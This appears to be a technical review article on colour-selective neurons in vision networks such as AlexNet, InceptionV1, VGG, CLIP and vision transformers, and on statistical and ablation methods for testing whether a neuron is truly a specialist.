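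Correlation between the channels still makes the estimated weights less precise. When the pairwise correlations are 0.9, each estimated weight has almost seven times the variance it would have if the channels varied independently, so the researcher needs almost seven times as many images for the same accuracy. Recolouring the images so that the channels vary independently avoids this, but it produces purple grass and green faces, and researchers may learn little from a neuron's response to those about how it responds to the photographs it was trained on.

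## What colour neurons have been found in trained vision networks

Most of what researchers know about individual colour neurons comes from convolutional networks built between 2012 and 2020 to name the object in a photograph. Those networks are now outdated, but the older counts of colour neurons are still the best evidence about single neurons, because most of the 2025 and 2026 work on newer kinds of network measures how a whole layer represents colour.

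### Colour separates from black and white

AlexNet was trained in 2012 on two graphics processors. For efficiency, its first two layers were split into halves that exchanged no information until the third layer. The design did not assign colour to either half, but after training, the first-layer filters in one half mostly responded to broad areas of colour. Those in the other half were mostly black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle.

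*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that retraining AlexNet consistently reproduces this split. It also appears in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, and in networks trained on Places, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. In a small network with four branches, two became largely black and white and two largely coloured, and within each pair one branch responded to finer detail than the other.

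Later layers can split in a similar way. Google's InceptionV1 has four branches in most of its layers. In the mixed3a layer, one branch holds only 32 of the 256 neurons, yet it contains all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. If the nine were scattered at random, the chance of this would be about 2.5 in a billion. The researchers calculated the odds after noticing the pattern, which weakens the evidence, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Filter size could be a better explanation, because this branch uses larger filters than its neighbours, but Voss and colleagues point out that the matching branch in the next layer has filters of the same size and specialises in curves.

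Branches don't seem to be necessary for the grouping. Voss and colleagues also examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They ignored the signs of the weights and looked for the main patterns in how strongly neurons connect. The largest pattern separated colour from black and white, so neurons that carry colour tend to feed different neurons from those that don't. The second largest appeared to separate neurons by fineness of detail.

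This is good evidence that neurons differentiate by colour, but the split is between colour and no colour. None of these networks developed a red branch and a green branch. The cause suggested by Voss and colleagues is a feedback loop, not a conflict over labels. In their account, if a branch happens to have some colour neurons early on, training favours later neurons that use colour, which in turn favours more colour neurons early on.

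Later work extended the finding beyond colour. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022) examines the role of gradient descent and finds that branched image-generating networks separate pictures of animals into parts such as fur, whiskers and spots. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) gives examples of branch specialisation from InceptionV1's later layers.

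### From colour axes to coloured shapes

*Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (Flachot and Gegenfurtner, 2018) found that the colour-responsive neurons in AlexNet's first layer were linear and broadly tuned to two directions in colour space, rather than each responding to one channel. Signals along these directions are uncorrelated, which makes the code efficient. The early layers also represented colour and brightness separately.

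If each neuron read one raw channel, the red, green and blue neurons would point in three directions, 120 degrees apart, once brightness was removed. Each would also have a large brightness component. Two colour directions with little brightness in them instead fit neurons that compute differences between channels, as expected when the channels are so strongly correlated.

Rafegas and Vanrell describe how neurons' responses to colour change with depth in a network trained on ImageNet. Neurons in the early layers respond along a few opponent axes. Beyond the first layer, neurons respond to single colour regions, and together they cover much of the hue circle. In the deeper layers, colour becomes entangled with shape, so a neuron responds to a coloured part of an object, a whole coloured shape or an object against a coloured surround.

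Rafegas and colleagues give the shares for VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, using their angle index.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Colour-selective | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 40% | 38 |
| 2 | 256 | 30% | 77 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 512 each | About 20% | 100 each |

The share of colour-selective neurons falls with depth, but their number rises because the later layers are larger. One neuron in the fourth layer responds to red mushrooms, so calling it either a red neuron or a mushroom neuron would be misleading. The 60% of first-layer neurons that don't count as colour-selective could also include some raw-channel neurons, because the angle index can give a raw-channel neuron almost the same score as a brightness neuron.

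VGG-M relies heavily on colour. When Rafegas and colleagues converted a set of ImageNet photographs to grey, the network's error rate on them rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. Some of that increase may have occurred because the network was trained on colour images.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed catalogue. It sorts the network's first 1,056 neurons into families by their connections and the images that excite them. Most neurons in the first layer are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, and the researchers found both kinds in the first layer of every vision model they had examined.

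In the earliest layers, the colour-contrast neurons respond to a change from one colour to something close to its complement, such as blue to yellow. By the third layer, some respond to a difference between the colour in the centre of their field and the colour around it. In the fourth, mixed3a, many respond to a contrast between a colour and the absence of colour. The same layer contains the black-and-white detectors. Olah and colleagues found that almost all of the large weights into one of these detectors are negative and come from colour neurons, so it responds when none of those neurons does. In the fifth layer, boundary detectors use a change of colour as one cue among several, and their response is largely the same whichever colour is on which side.

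Olah and colleagues call their neuron families ad hoc and say they spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a follow-up on the same network, calls neurons that respond to unrelated things a major limitation of the project. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that colour-contrast neurons exist, but weaker evidence that each one responds only to colour contrast.

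In *Color for object recognition* (2021), Flachot and Gegenfurtner later studied hidden layers in AlexNet and two deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They took the image patches that excite each neuron most and divided each patch into regions by colour. This method suits deeper neurons, which may respond to colour only when the right shape is present. *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Flachot's thesis, includes both studies and concludes that such networks are more sensitive to changes in hue than in saturation. It also reports single- and double-opponent neurons in early layers. A double-opponent neuron responds strongly to patterns of colour, such as a red-green border, but weakly or not at all to a uniform patch.

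*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* found that such a network can also represent colour categories. This result concerns the network as a whole, which can represent a category without having a neuron dedicated to it.

### What a narrow layer does to colour

The largest study of colour neurons is by Harris and colleagues, who trained 2,490 small networks to see how architecture affects them. Each network has two convolutional layers that represent the retina, then zero to four more that represent the visual cortex, and finally a classifier. The second retinal layer is a bottleneck of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Combining these six bottleneck widths with the five possible numbers of cortical layers gives 30 designs. The researchers trained each design ten times from different random weights on each of eight image sets, and three times on ImageNet.

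The networks in the main experiment learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Nearly 100% of neurons in the narrowest bottleneck were colour-opponent, and this share fell as the bottleneck widened. In the layer after a narrow bottleneck, most neurons were tuned to colour but not opponent, and opponency returned in the next layer. Harris and colleagues suggest that the layer in between just preserves the opponent code for later layers to use.

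In a bottleneck one neuron wide, all the information that later layers use has to fit in one number per position. A neuron that responded only to the red channel would lose green and blue, while an opponent neuron, which contrasts channels, keeps some information from each channel it combines. Opponency is therefore useful in such a layer, but it can't come from neurons dividing the signals among themselves, because there is only one neuron.

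The colour code also depended on the network's design. Deep networks with narrow bottlenecks learned a simple code, in which bottleneck neurons were close to linear and were excited by some channels and inhibited by others. These networks had more neurons than other designs that were excited by blue and inhibited by yellow, red or green. Shallow networks with wide bottlenecks learned a more complex code, in which some neurons preferred intermediate hues such as orange-red. To check this, the researchers measured how quickly the bottleneck's total response changes as the hue changes. The result consisted of nearly straight lines for deep, narrow networks and was strongly curved for shallow, wide ones.

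Across all the designs, the most common contrast was green against magenta. Neurons with this contrast use all three channels, with green opposed to red and blue. Of the colour differences in ImageNet's pixels, this one varies least. If the same is true of CIFAR-10, the contrast wasn't the most common simply because it varied most.

Harris and colleagues then changed the training images.

| Training images | Effect on colour-opponent neurons |
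|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in CIELAB coordinates | Almost the same distribution across layers |
| CIFAR-10 with the colour channels shuffled at random | Most disappear, though neurons opponent to spatial patterns remain |
| CIFAR-10 cut into squares and rearranged | Fewer |
| Photographs of house numbers | Few, with only a slight increase in narrow bottlenecks |
| ImageNet | Fewer, and the share drops quickly as the bottleneck widens |
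| Six kinds of natural scene | Many more than with ImageNet, especially in the bottleneck |

The ImageNet result is hard to interpret, because these small networks reached an accuracy of only 5–20% on it.

The house numbers and the shuffled channels are more relevant to the conjecture. A house number of any colour can contain any digit, so images with the same strong colour often have different labels. Shuffling has a similar effect, because a given channel no longer represents the same colour in every image. If conflict over labels were enough to produce colour neurons, networks trained on either set should have many of them. Instead, colour-opponent neurons were common only where colour helped with the task. Harris and colleagues didn't measure gradients, however, so the gradients from colour may have been small throughout these runs. They also counted only opponent neurons, and with their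 black baseline, that count would leave out a neuron that takes input from a single channel.

### Colour preferences before training

Harris and colleagues recorded which hue excited each neuron most and which inhibited it most, before and after training. In untrained networks, these hues already clustered at red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, where every colour channel is either fully on or fully off.

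They explain that an untrained network is a smooth function, so a neuron excited by a channel responds most when that channel is at its maximum. Between red and yellow on the hue circle, only the green channel changes, rising from 0 to 1, so a one-pixel neuron's total before the ReLU must rise or fall steadily. With red, green and blue weights of (0.6, −0.3, −0.5), the total is 0.6 for red, 0.45 for orange and 0.3 for yellow. A linear neuron can therefore never prefer orange to both red and yellow. The same reasoning applies to the other five stretches of the circle.

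This makes it easy to mistake other neurons for channel specialists. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, one neuron in six responds most strongly to each of the six hues, so half of all random neurons respond most strongly to pure red, green or blue. But only about 2% come close to reading a single channel, with one weight at least ten times as large as each of the others.

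A neuron that responds only to the red channel responds equally to every hue from magenta through red to yellow, so a peak at pure red alone is a sign that the neuron subtracts the other channels.

Claims about learned colour preferences need an untrained network for comparison. In Harris and colleagues' networks, training left fewer neurons that preferred red, yellow, cyan or blue, and more that preferred green or magenta. Some bottleneck neurons came to prefer an orange-red or a blue-cyan, hues that no linear neuron could prefer.

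Two further experiments help separate the effects of the training images from those of the file format. When the researchers rotated every hue in the training images by 90 degrees, the orange-red preference moved by exactly 90 degrees, to green, while the main peaks moved to whichever of the six extreme hues lay closest to their rotated positions. When they supplied the images in CIELAB coordinates, which describe colour as lightness, green against red, and blue against yellow, untrained networks preferred the extremes of those coordinates, but trained networks still developed the orange-red and blue-cyan preferences. The neurons tuned to in-between hues thus reflect the colours in the photographs, while a preference for pure red or blue may come more from how a computer stores images.

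Hue tuning can also arise without labels. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) fitted a model that describes each colour in natural scenes using as few active units as possible. With six units, the model's tuning curves resembled people's judgements of how much red, yellow, green and blue a colour contains. This is a coding model, not a trained vision network, but because it uses no labels, conflicts between labels can't explain its colour units.

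### Colour neurons in CLIP

Newer image networks often learn from captions. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) has one network for images and another for text, trained together on 400 million pairs to match each image with its caption. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) examines a version of CLIP whose image network is convolutional, so the older methods still apply.

Arias and colleagues used the index that compares colour patches with grey ones, with 100 ImageNet patches per neuron. The share of colour-selective neurons was slightly lower than in networks trained only to recognise objects. They suggest that neurons for reading text may have taken the place of colour-selective ones, though they didn't test this. The neurons' preferred hues closely followed the distribution of hues in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965, but some of that agreement may come from using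 ImageNet patches as the test images.

To find out what the neurons respond to, Arias and colleagues used 495,000 images of a colour name, such as "red", printed in a second colour on a background of a third. They sorted the neurons into five types:

- colour neurons, which respond to a particular colour in the letters or the background
- word neurons, which respond to any text
- colour-word neurons, which respond to one colour name whatever colour it is printed in
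- multimodal colour neurons, which respond to a colour and also to its name
- neurons that these images hardly activate

Early layers contained many colour neurons, and those for black, white or grey outnumbered those for other colours. Colour-word neurons became more common with depth. Surprisingly, multimodal colour neurons appeared in shallow layers, whereas earlier research had found multimodal neurons only in deep ones. If the classification is right, these neurons make "one signal" hard to define, because each responds to one concept, such as redness, but to two very different patterns of pixels.

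A neuron in a shallow layer covers only a small part of the image, so it may respond to a letter fragment common in the word "red" rather than to the whole word. Showing it words such as "bed" and "rod" would be a simple check.

When asked for the colour of a word's letters, CLIP also tends to give the colour that the word names. On a white background, it chose the letter colour for 16.7% of the images and the named colour for 81.1%. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, looked for the cause in CLIP's embeddings, the final list of numbers it produces for each image. For each ink colour and each word, they averaged the embeddings of all images containing it, using only the coordinates that responded consistently.

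The resulting vectors for words were long and distinct. Those for ink colours were less than half as long on average, and the typical cosine similarity between any two was 0.79, an angle of 38 degrees. If each colour had its own coordinates, the angle would be close to 90 degrees. Subtracting one word's vector from an embedding and adding another's made CLIP favour the new word every time. The same procedure worked for ink colours in 36.67% of cases.

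So different colours mostly share the same coordinates at CLIP's output. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may miss colour information spread more widely across the embedding. Their result also doesn't cover CLIP's early layers, where Arias and colleagues found most of the colour neurons.

### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers that every layer updates. What counts as a neuron is less obvious in these models than in convolutional networks. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to the angle of lines, uses several definitions. One treats every number in a patch's list as a neuron. Another uses the units inside each layer that have an activation function, which are closer to the neurons of a convolutional network. The number of colour neurons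 found in a transformer will also depend on the definition used.

So far, colour studies have mostly tested whole layers rather than individual neurons. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven vision transformers. They trained simple classifiers to predict the colour of the main object and, separately, the colour of the background from each model's output for 7,744 photographs. For models trained with captions, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, the gap was at most two points.

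The models differed in more than their training task, so Igali and Shamoi don't claim that the task caused the gap. The pattern resembles one in the deeper layers of convolutional networks, where colour becomes tied to objects. But the classifiers could combine every number in the output, so they would work equally well whether each colour had its own unit or no unit responded to colour alone.

The term "colour selectivity" can be misleading. *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (Bahador, 2025) uses it for a model that estimates the angle of a coloured line. The average error was 38 degrees for blue lines and 27 for orange ones. This shows that colour affects the model's accuracy, but it doesn't measure the colour tuning of any neuron.

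### How common each kind of colour neuron is

None of these studies counted all four possibilities in the same network, so any ranking has to combine different networks and measures.

| What the neuron tracks | Where researchers have found it | How common it seems to be |
|---|---|---|
| One raw channel | No clear case in these studies | Probably rare, but without a direct count |
| A difference between colours | First layers of AlexNet and InceptionV1, narrow bottlenecks | The usual kind of colour neuron in a first layer |
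| A particular hue | Beyond the first layer, and in wide bottlenecks | Regular, but without a reliable share |
| Colour joined with shape | Deeper layers of convolutional networks | Probably most of the 20% or so that are colour-selective there |

The first row matters most for the conjecture, but its evidence is indirect. The popular indices tend to miss raw-channel neurons, so their absence from the published counts proves little. The two colour directions in AlexNet's first layer are better evidence against the conjecture, because neurons that each respond to a separate channel should have produced three. A direct count would be easy for first layers, since the weights of many trained networks are public. To support the conjecture, the share of filters that take almost all their input from one channel would have to be clearly above the 2% or so that random weights produce.

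## Checking that an apparent specialist is real and matters to the network

A first-layer filter's weights show which colour channels it reads. Researchers usually label deeper neurons by scoring each one against a list of signals and giving it the label that fits best. Some high scores come from luck, and others reflect something that almost any direction in the layer would show. Even a neuron that does respond to red may have little effect on the network's answers.

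### Luck in a large search

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, scored each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network against 1,825 concepts, which gave 934,400 scores. If no neuron had anything to do with any concept, the scores were independent, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting as high, about 934 scores would still be expected to count as high by luck.

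| Signals on the list | Scores | High scores from luck | Neurons with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 5,632 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1,825 | 934,400 | 934 | 430 |

With the longest list, 430 of the 512 neurons would get a label by chance alone. These figures don't describe the results of Bau and colleagues, who used a fixed threshold on overlap instead, but they show why a score that would be impressive for one neuron means little after a search.

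A shuffled-label null measures how high luck can reach in a particular search:

1. Shuffle the labels across the images, keeping all the labels of any one image together.
2. Repeat the whole search, including the choice of each neuron's best label, and record the highest score in the layer.
3. Do this 1,000 times and find the value that only 50 of the 1,000 recorded scores exceed.

If the score is a correlation over 1,000 images, one neuron's score for one colour will exceed 0.05 by chance about 5% of the time. With 512 neurons and 11 colours, the highest score has the same 5% chance of exceeding about 0.14, and with 1,825 concepts that threshold rises to about 0.17. When shuffling labels between images, keeping each image's labels together preserves the links between signals such as red and orange. A method that compares positions within images should shuffle whole label maps, because neighbouring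 positions are alike and shuffling single pixels would underestimate the scores that can arise by chance.

The neuron that scores highest in a search also tends to have an inflated score, because chance helped it rank first. Measuring it again on images not used in the search corrects this.

Beating the null rules out only chance. A neuron that responds to brightness would still easily pass as a red-channel neuron, because brightness and the red channel rise and fall together. An untrained network is a useful second baseline because its neurons already prefer the hues at which each channel is fully on or off.

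### Single neurons against random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether single neurons are special. They compared the images that most excited individual neurons with those that produced the highest response along random directions, which mix many neurons. In a network trained on handwritten digits, both methods found sets of digits that shared a stroke or a loop. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that random directions were as interpretable as neurons, which would make a label such as "red neuron" fairly arbitrary.

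Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion by measuring instead of inspecting images by eye. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a random rotation to their responses, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all 256. They then counted how many different concepts had a detector, using the overlap score (IoU) and its threshold of 0.04. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts than the original. Partial rotations caused smaller losses.

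Rotating a layer's responses destroys no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, by retraining the layers above. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated responses and 51.9% with the original ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

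The two findings are compatible because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the strongest responses. Suppose a neuron responds 40 to butterflies and 0 to everything else, and a random direction gives it a weight of 0.1. Butterflies then add 4 to the response along that direction. If the other neurons add between −2 and 2, spread evenly, butterfly images still produce the strongest responses. But if only one image in a hundred shows a butterfly, the other neurons account for about 90% of the variance in the response. Zhou and colleagues saw something like this with a detector for heads. The top images for a mixture of neurons looked consistent, but the mixture overlapped less with heads across the whole dataset than the single neuron did.

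The rotation experiment is good evidence that neurons are better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions available, since a random mixture of 256 neurons is a weak baseline. Most of the concepts were not colours, so the 80% figure may not apply to colour.

Network Dissection's test for colour neurons is much stricter for common colours than for rare ones, because it counts only the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's responses as active. If a colour covers 12.5% of all pixels, even a neuron active only on that colour has an IoU of 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, which doesn't exceed the method's threshold of 0.04. If a colour covers 10% of pixels, at least 81% of the neuron's active area has to be that colour. The method gives every pixel one of 11 colour names, so the average name covers 9% of pixels.

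Zhou and colleagues also report how people described the neurons in the scene-trained AlexNet after seeing the image patches that excited each one most.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Described by a colour | Share | Automatic labels that raters accepted for these neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 36 | 38% | 44% |
| 2 | 256 | 45 | 18% | 53% |
| 3 | 384 | 44 | 11% | 55% |
| 4 | 384 | 19 | 5% | 42% |
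| 5 | 256 | 12 | 5% | 67% |

The first-layer share is close to the 40% that Rafegas and colleagues found in VGG-M with their angle index. The deeper shares are much lower than theirs, perhaps because people describe a neuron that responds to red mushrooms as a mushroom neuron. Raters rejected the automatic label for about half of the colour neurons in most layers, so the automatic counts of colour detectors should be read with caution.

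A network trained to colour in grey photographs provides a negative control because it never receives colour as input. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in it.

How well neurons match nameable signals also depends on how the network is trained, so two networks that see the same images, with the same conflicts between labels, can differ a lot. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's responses during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for training to rotate the layer.

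### Whether the same neuron appears again

A neuron in one trained network might specialise in red only because of that network's starting weights. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors, but the detectors themselves may have differed.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched individual neurons instead. They gave two models the same inputs and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match, and are called "Rosetta Neurons", if each is the other's most strongly correlated counterpart. The researchers compared language models of about 100 million to 30 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens, or pieces of text. They also compared image generators with recognition models of up to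 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated images.

Larger models shared more neurons, but these made up a smaller fraction of each model's total. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both text and vision. At an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches.

The cleanest test of repeatability compares two copies of the same language model, trained from different random seeds.

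| Neurons in each copy | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
| 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

Most neurons therefore have no counterpart by this rule, even in a twin of the same model. A neuron with two near-copies can match only one of them, so the rule misses some counterparts. It also sets no minimum correlation, so it can accept weak matches. To test how many matches arise by chance, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the input positions for one model before matching models from different families. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, so few of the real matches are due to chance.

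The thousands of matches also suggest that the networks share preferred axes, at least in part of each network. If training did not favour single neurons over other directions in activation space, two networks could learn the same space rotated differently, and their neurons would be unlikely to match. Rotating one network's responses before matching would test this more directly than shuffling its inputs or using untrained models.

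Dravid and colleagues then compared the selectivity of matched and unmatched neurons. In language models, they measured how strongly a neuron's output weights favour a few tokens over the rest of the vocabulary. This measure rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for unmatched ones. In vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the images shared one coherent feature. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones.

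The vision result depends on the images that activate each neuron most, so a neuron that responds strongly to red and moderately to wheels could pass as a specialist. A second measure, the kurtosis of each neuron's total before its activation function, gave a similar trend in both text and vision. Kurtosis is high when a neuron is usually inactive and occasionally very active, so a neuron that responds to two unrelated rare things would also score highly. Dravid and colleagues treat all of these measures as proxies.

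One of their experiments avoids both problems. They chose a matched neuron whose top passages in a general collection of text were JavaScript, then used its average response to pick functions from a separate collection of code in six programming languages. JavaScript made up about 6% of that collection. The neuron's selection matched the true JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, chosen in the same way, scored 0.09. Because they chose the neuron on different data from the test, luck in the search can't explain the result. The experiment shows that one neuron can separate a category almost completely, at least from similar categories, but it is a single hand-picked case.

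Recurrence across networks is limited evidence for exclusive specialisation. If red and wheels often occur together in the training images, two networks could both learn the same mixed neuron. The totals also combine neurons of every kind, so they don't show how often colour neurons recur. Dravid and colleagues propose that the features that reduce the loss most have neurons largely dedicated to them. Their explanation doesn't involve opposing signals.

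### What happens when a selective neuron is missing

A neuron can pass all of these tests and still do nothing useful. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed neurons one at a time and compared the rise in loss on test images with each neuron's class selectivity. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation.

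This doesn't settle the matter for colour, because class selectivity measures a preference for one label, such as "truck", and an excellent colour neuron can have very little of it. Suppose a neuron responds with 1 to images containing red and 0 to all others, and red appears in 30% of one class's images and 20% of every other class's. Its class selectivity is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2, although it is a perfect red detector. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features. Ukita tested a simple visual feature, the angle of an edge, in the same year and found that removing neurons selective for it did more harm than removing less selective ones (summarised in Leavitt and Morcos, 2020, *Selectivity considered harmful*).

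The effect of silencing a neuron also depends on the value it is fixed at. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at zero did less damage than fixing them at their average response. But for a colour neuron with a positive bias, zero can itself indicate a colour. A red-minus-green neuron with a bias of 0.5 responds 0.5 to grey and 0 to pure green, so setting it to zero sends later layers the value that green would produce, whatever the image shows. A researcher who wants to remove the colour information without adding a false colour could fix the neuron at its response to grey instead.

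Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply to Morcos and colleagues, reports that removing one selective neuron can sharply reduce accuracy on a single class. Leavitt and Morcos add that, in those experiments, the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the neuron preferred, and that gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

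Bau and colleagues showed how large the difference can be in their 2020 study of VGG-16. They used training images to rank the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, then tested the ranking on other images.

| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming all 365 kinds of scene |
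|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four neurons most important for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 17 percentage points, while removing even 20 neurons lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern across the 365 classes. They also found that neurons important to many classes matched nameable concepts better than neurons important to one class or none, which goes against the idea that the network doesn't use interpretable neurons.

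For a colour neuron, the equivalent test would use images that the network classifies correctly in colour but wrongly in grey. If removing the neuron lowers accuracy on those images much more than on other images, the network probably uses it for colour.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a neuron. It can't show whether training needed to produce selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore built selectivity into the loss:

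loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

A positive α rewards selective neurons and a negative α penalises them. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with different values of α.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at 0 |
| 5 | Higher than at 0 | About 25% |

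On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Networks can evidently classify images well with neurons that barely favour any class.

The penalty on selectivity in single neurons might have just moved that selectivity into mixtures of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching each layer for the directions with the highest class selectivity. Those directions also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into mixtures.

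The result concerns whether a network needs to learn selective neurons. An ordinary network that has learned them may still depend on them. The equivalent experiment for colour would have to penalise selectivity for hue or for a single channel, and a network could plausibly still perform well by replacing single-channel neurons with ones that respond to contrasts between channels.

### Selective neurons early in training

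A selective neuron may also have mattered earlier in training but no longer matter. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity in ResNet-50 over 90 epochs (passes through ImageNet). Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

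Removing the most selective neurons in early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, but even in those epochs, removing neurons at random did more. The stronger evidence comes from heavily penalising selectivity in those layers at different times. Networks penalised from the start ended up clearly less accurate, while those that trained for just one epoch before the penalty began did almost as well as networks that were never penalised.

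Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers are mostly left over from a brief period early in training when they were needed. They suspect that the network is close to linear at that stage, so later layers can pass on crude predictions from earlier ones. The penalty on selectivity may also have disrupted early training in some other way, since a weak version applied from the start made little difference. Rewarding extra selectivity during this period didn't help.

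The timing is suggestive because raw colours are also among the first opposing signals to dominate training. In the largest pair of language models that differed only in random seed, Dravid and colleagues found that the number of matches also peaked early, at 9,770 after 1,000 steps, then fell to 3,787 before settling at around 5,200. None of these studies links the early peak to conflicts between labels, but they give a good reason to measure neurons throughout training. A search of the finished network could miss specialists that existed only briefly, and an ablation could dismiss others that mattered only earlier in training.

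### Backup neurons and stimulation

When several neurons carry the same signal, removing one of them may change almost nothing. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the score for "fire engine" when an image contains a lot of red, and the only alternative, "van", scores 0. Removing one neuron lowers the "fire engine" score from 6 to 4, so the network still chooses "fire engine".

| Red neurons working | Score for "fire engine" | Probability of "fire engine" |
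|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

Removing any one of the three neurons lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Removing all three leaves the network with no information about the image. The effect also occurs in trained networks, as in the earlier example of the six neurons that favour a vowel after "an". Some training methods encourage it. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and Morcos and colleagues note that a network can become robust to this by copying a signal to several places.

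Removing neurons in groups avoids this problem. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment of this kind that found selectivity mildly beneficial, although removing one neuron at a time had suggested otherwise. A group test needs a control group of the same size from the same layers. Using such a control, Dravid and colleagues found that removing 2,672 matched neurons, about 7% of the total, from a small language model made its predictions far worse than removing the same number of unmatched neurons.

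Removing a neuron tests whether the network needs it. To test whether the neuron's activity is enough to change the answer, the researcher stimulates it, raising its response on an image that lacks its signal, and records what changes. In the fire-engine example, switching on one neuron for a grey vehicle raises the probability from 50% to 88%, even though its two neighbours could have done the same job.

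Bau and colleagues used both methods on networks that generate pictures. Turning off 20 tree neurons in a network that draws churches removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door neurons added doors to buildings. A door appeared where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree, so the neurons' effect depended on what the rest of the network was computing. A test on one kind of image could have missed it.

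A response far above the neuron's normal range may produce effects that never occur in ordinary use, so the stimulation should stay within that range. If raising a supposed red neuron's response to a picture of a grey car shifts the network's scores in the same way as making the car red in the picture, the neuron probably carries redness to the later layers. If raising the response also shifts the scores towards "wheel", the neuron carries something else as well.

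### When to call a neuron a specialist

The word "specialist" can stand for three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Results that would justify it |
|---|---|
| This neuron responds to red and to little else | On fresh images, its score beats the shuffled-label threshold and the scores of random directions, and no rival signal explains much of its remaining response |
| The network uses this neuron for red | Removing it, or the group it belongs to, does more harm than removing matched neurons, mainly on images where red matters, and stimulating it has the effect of adding red |
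| Training tends to produce such neurons | The same type appears from different starting weights, and more often than in untrained networks |

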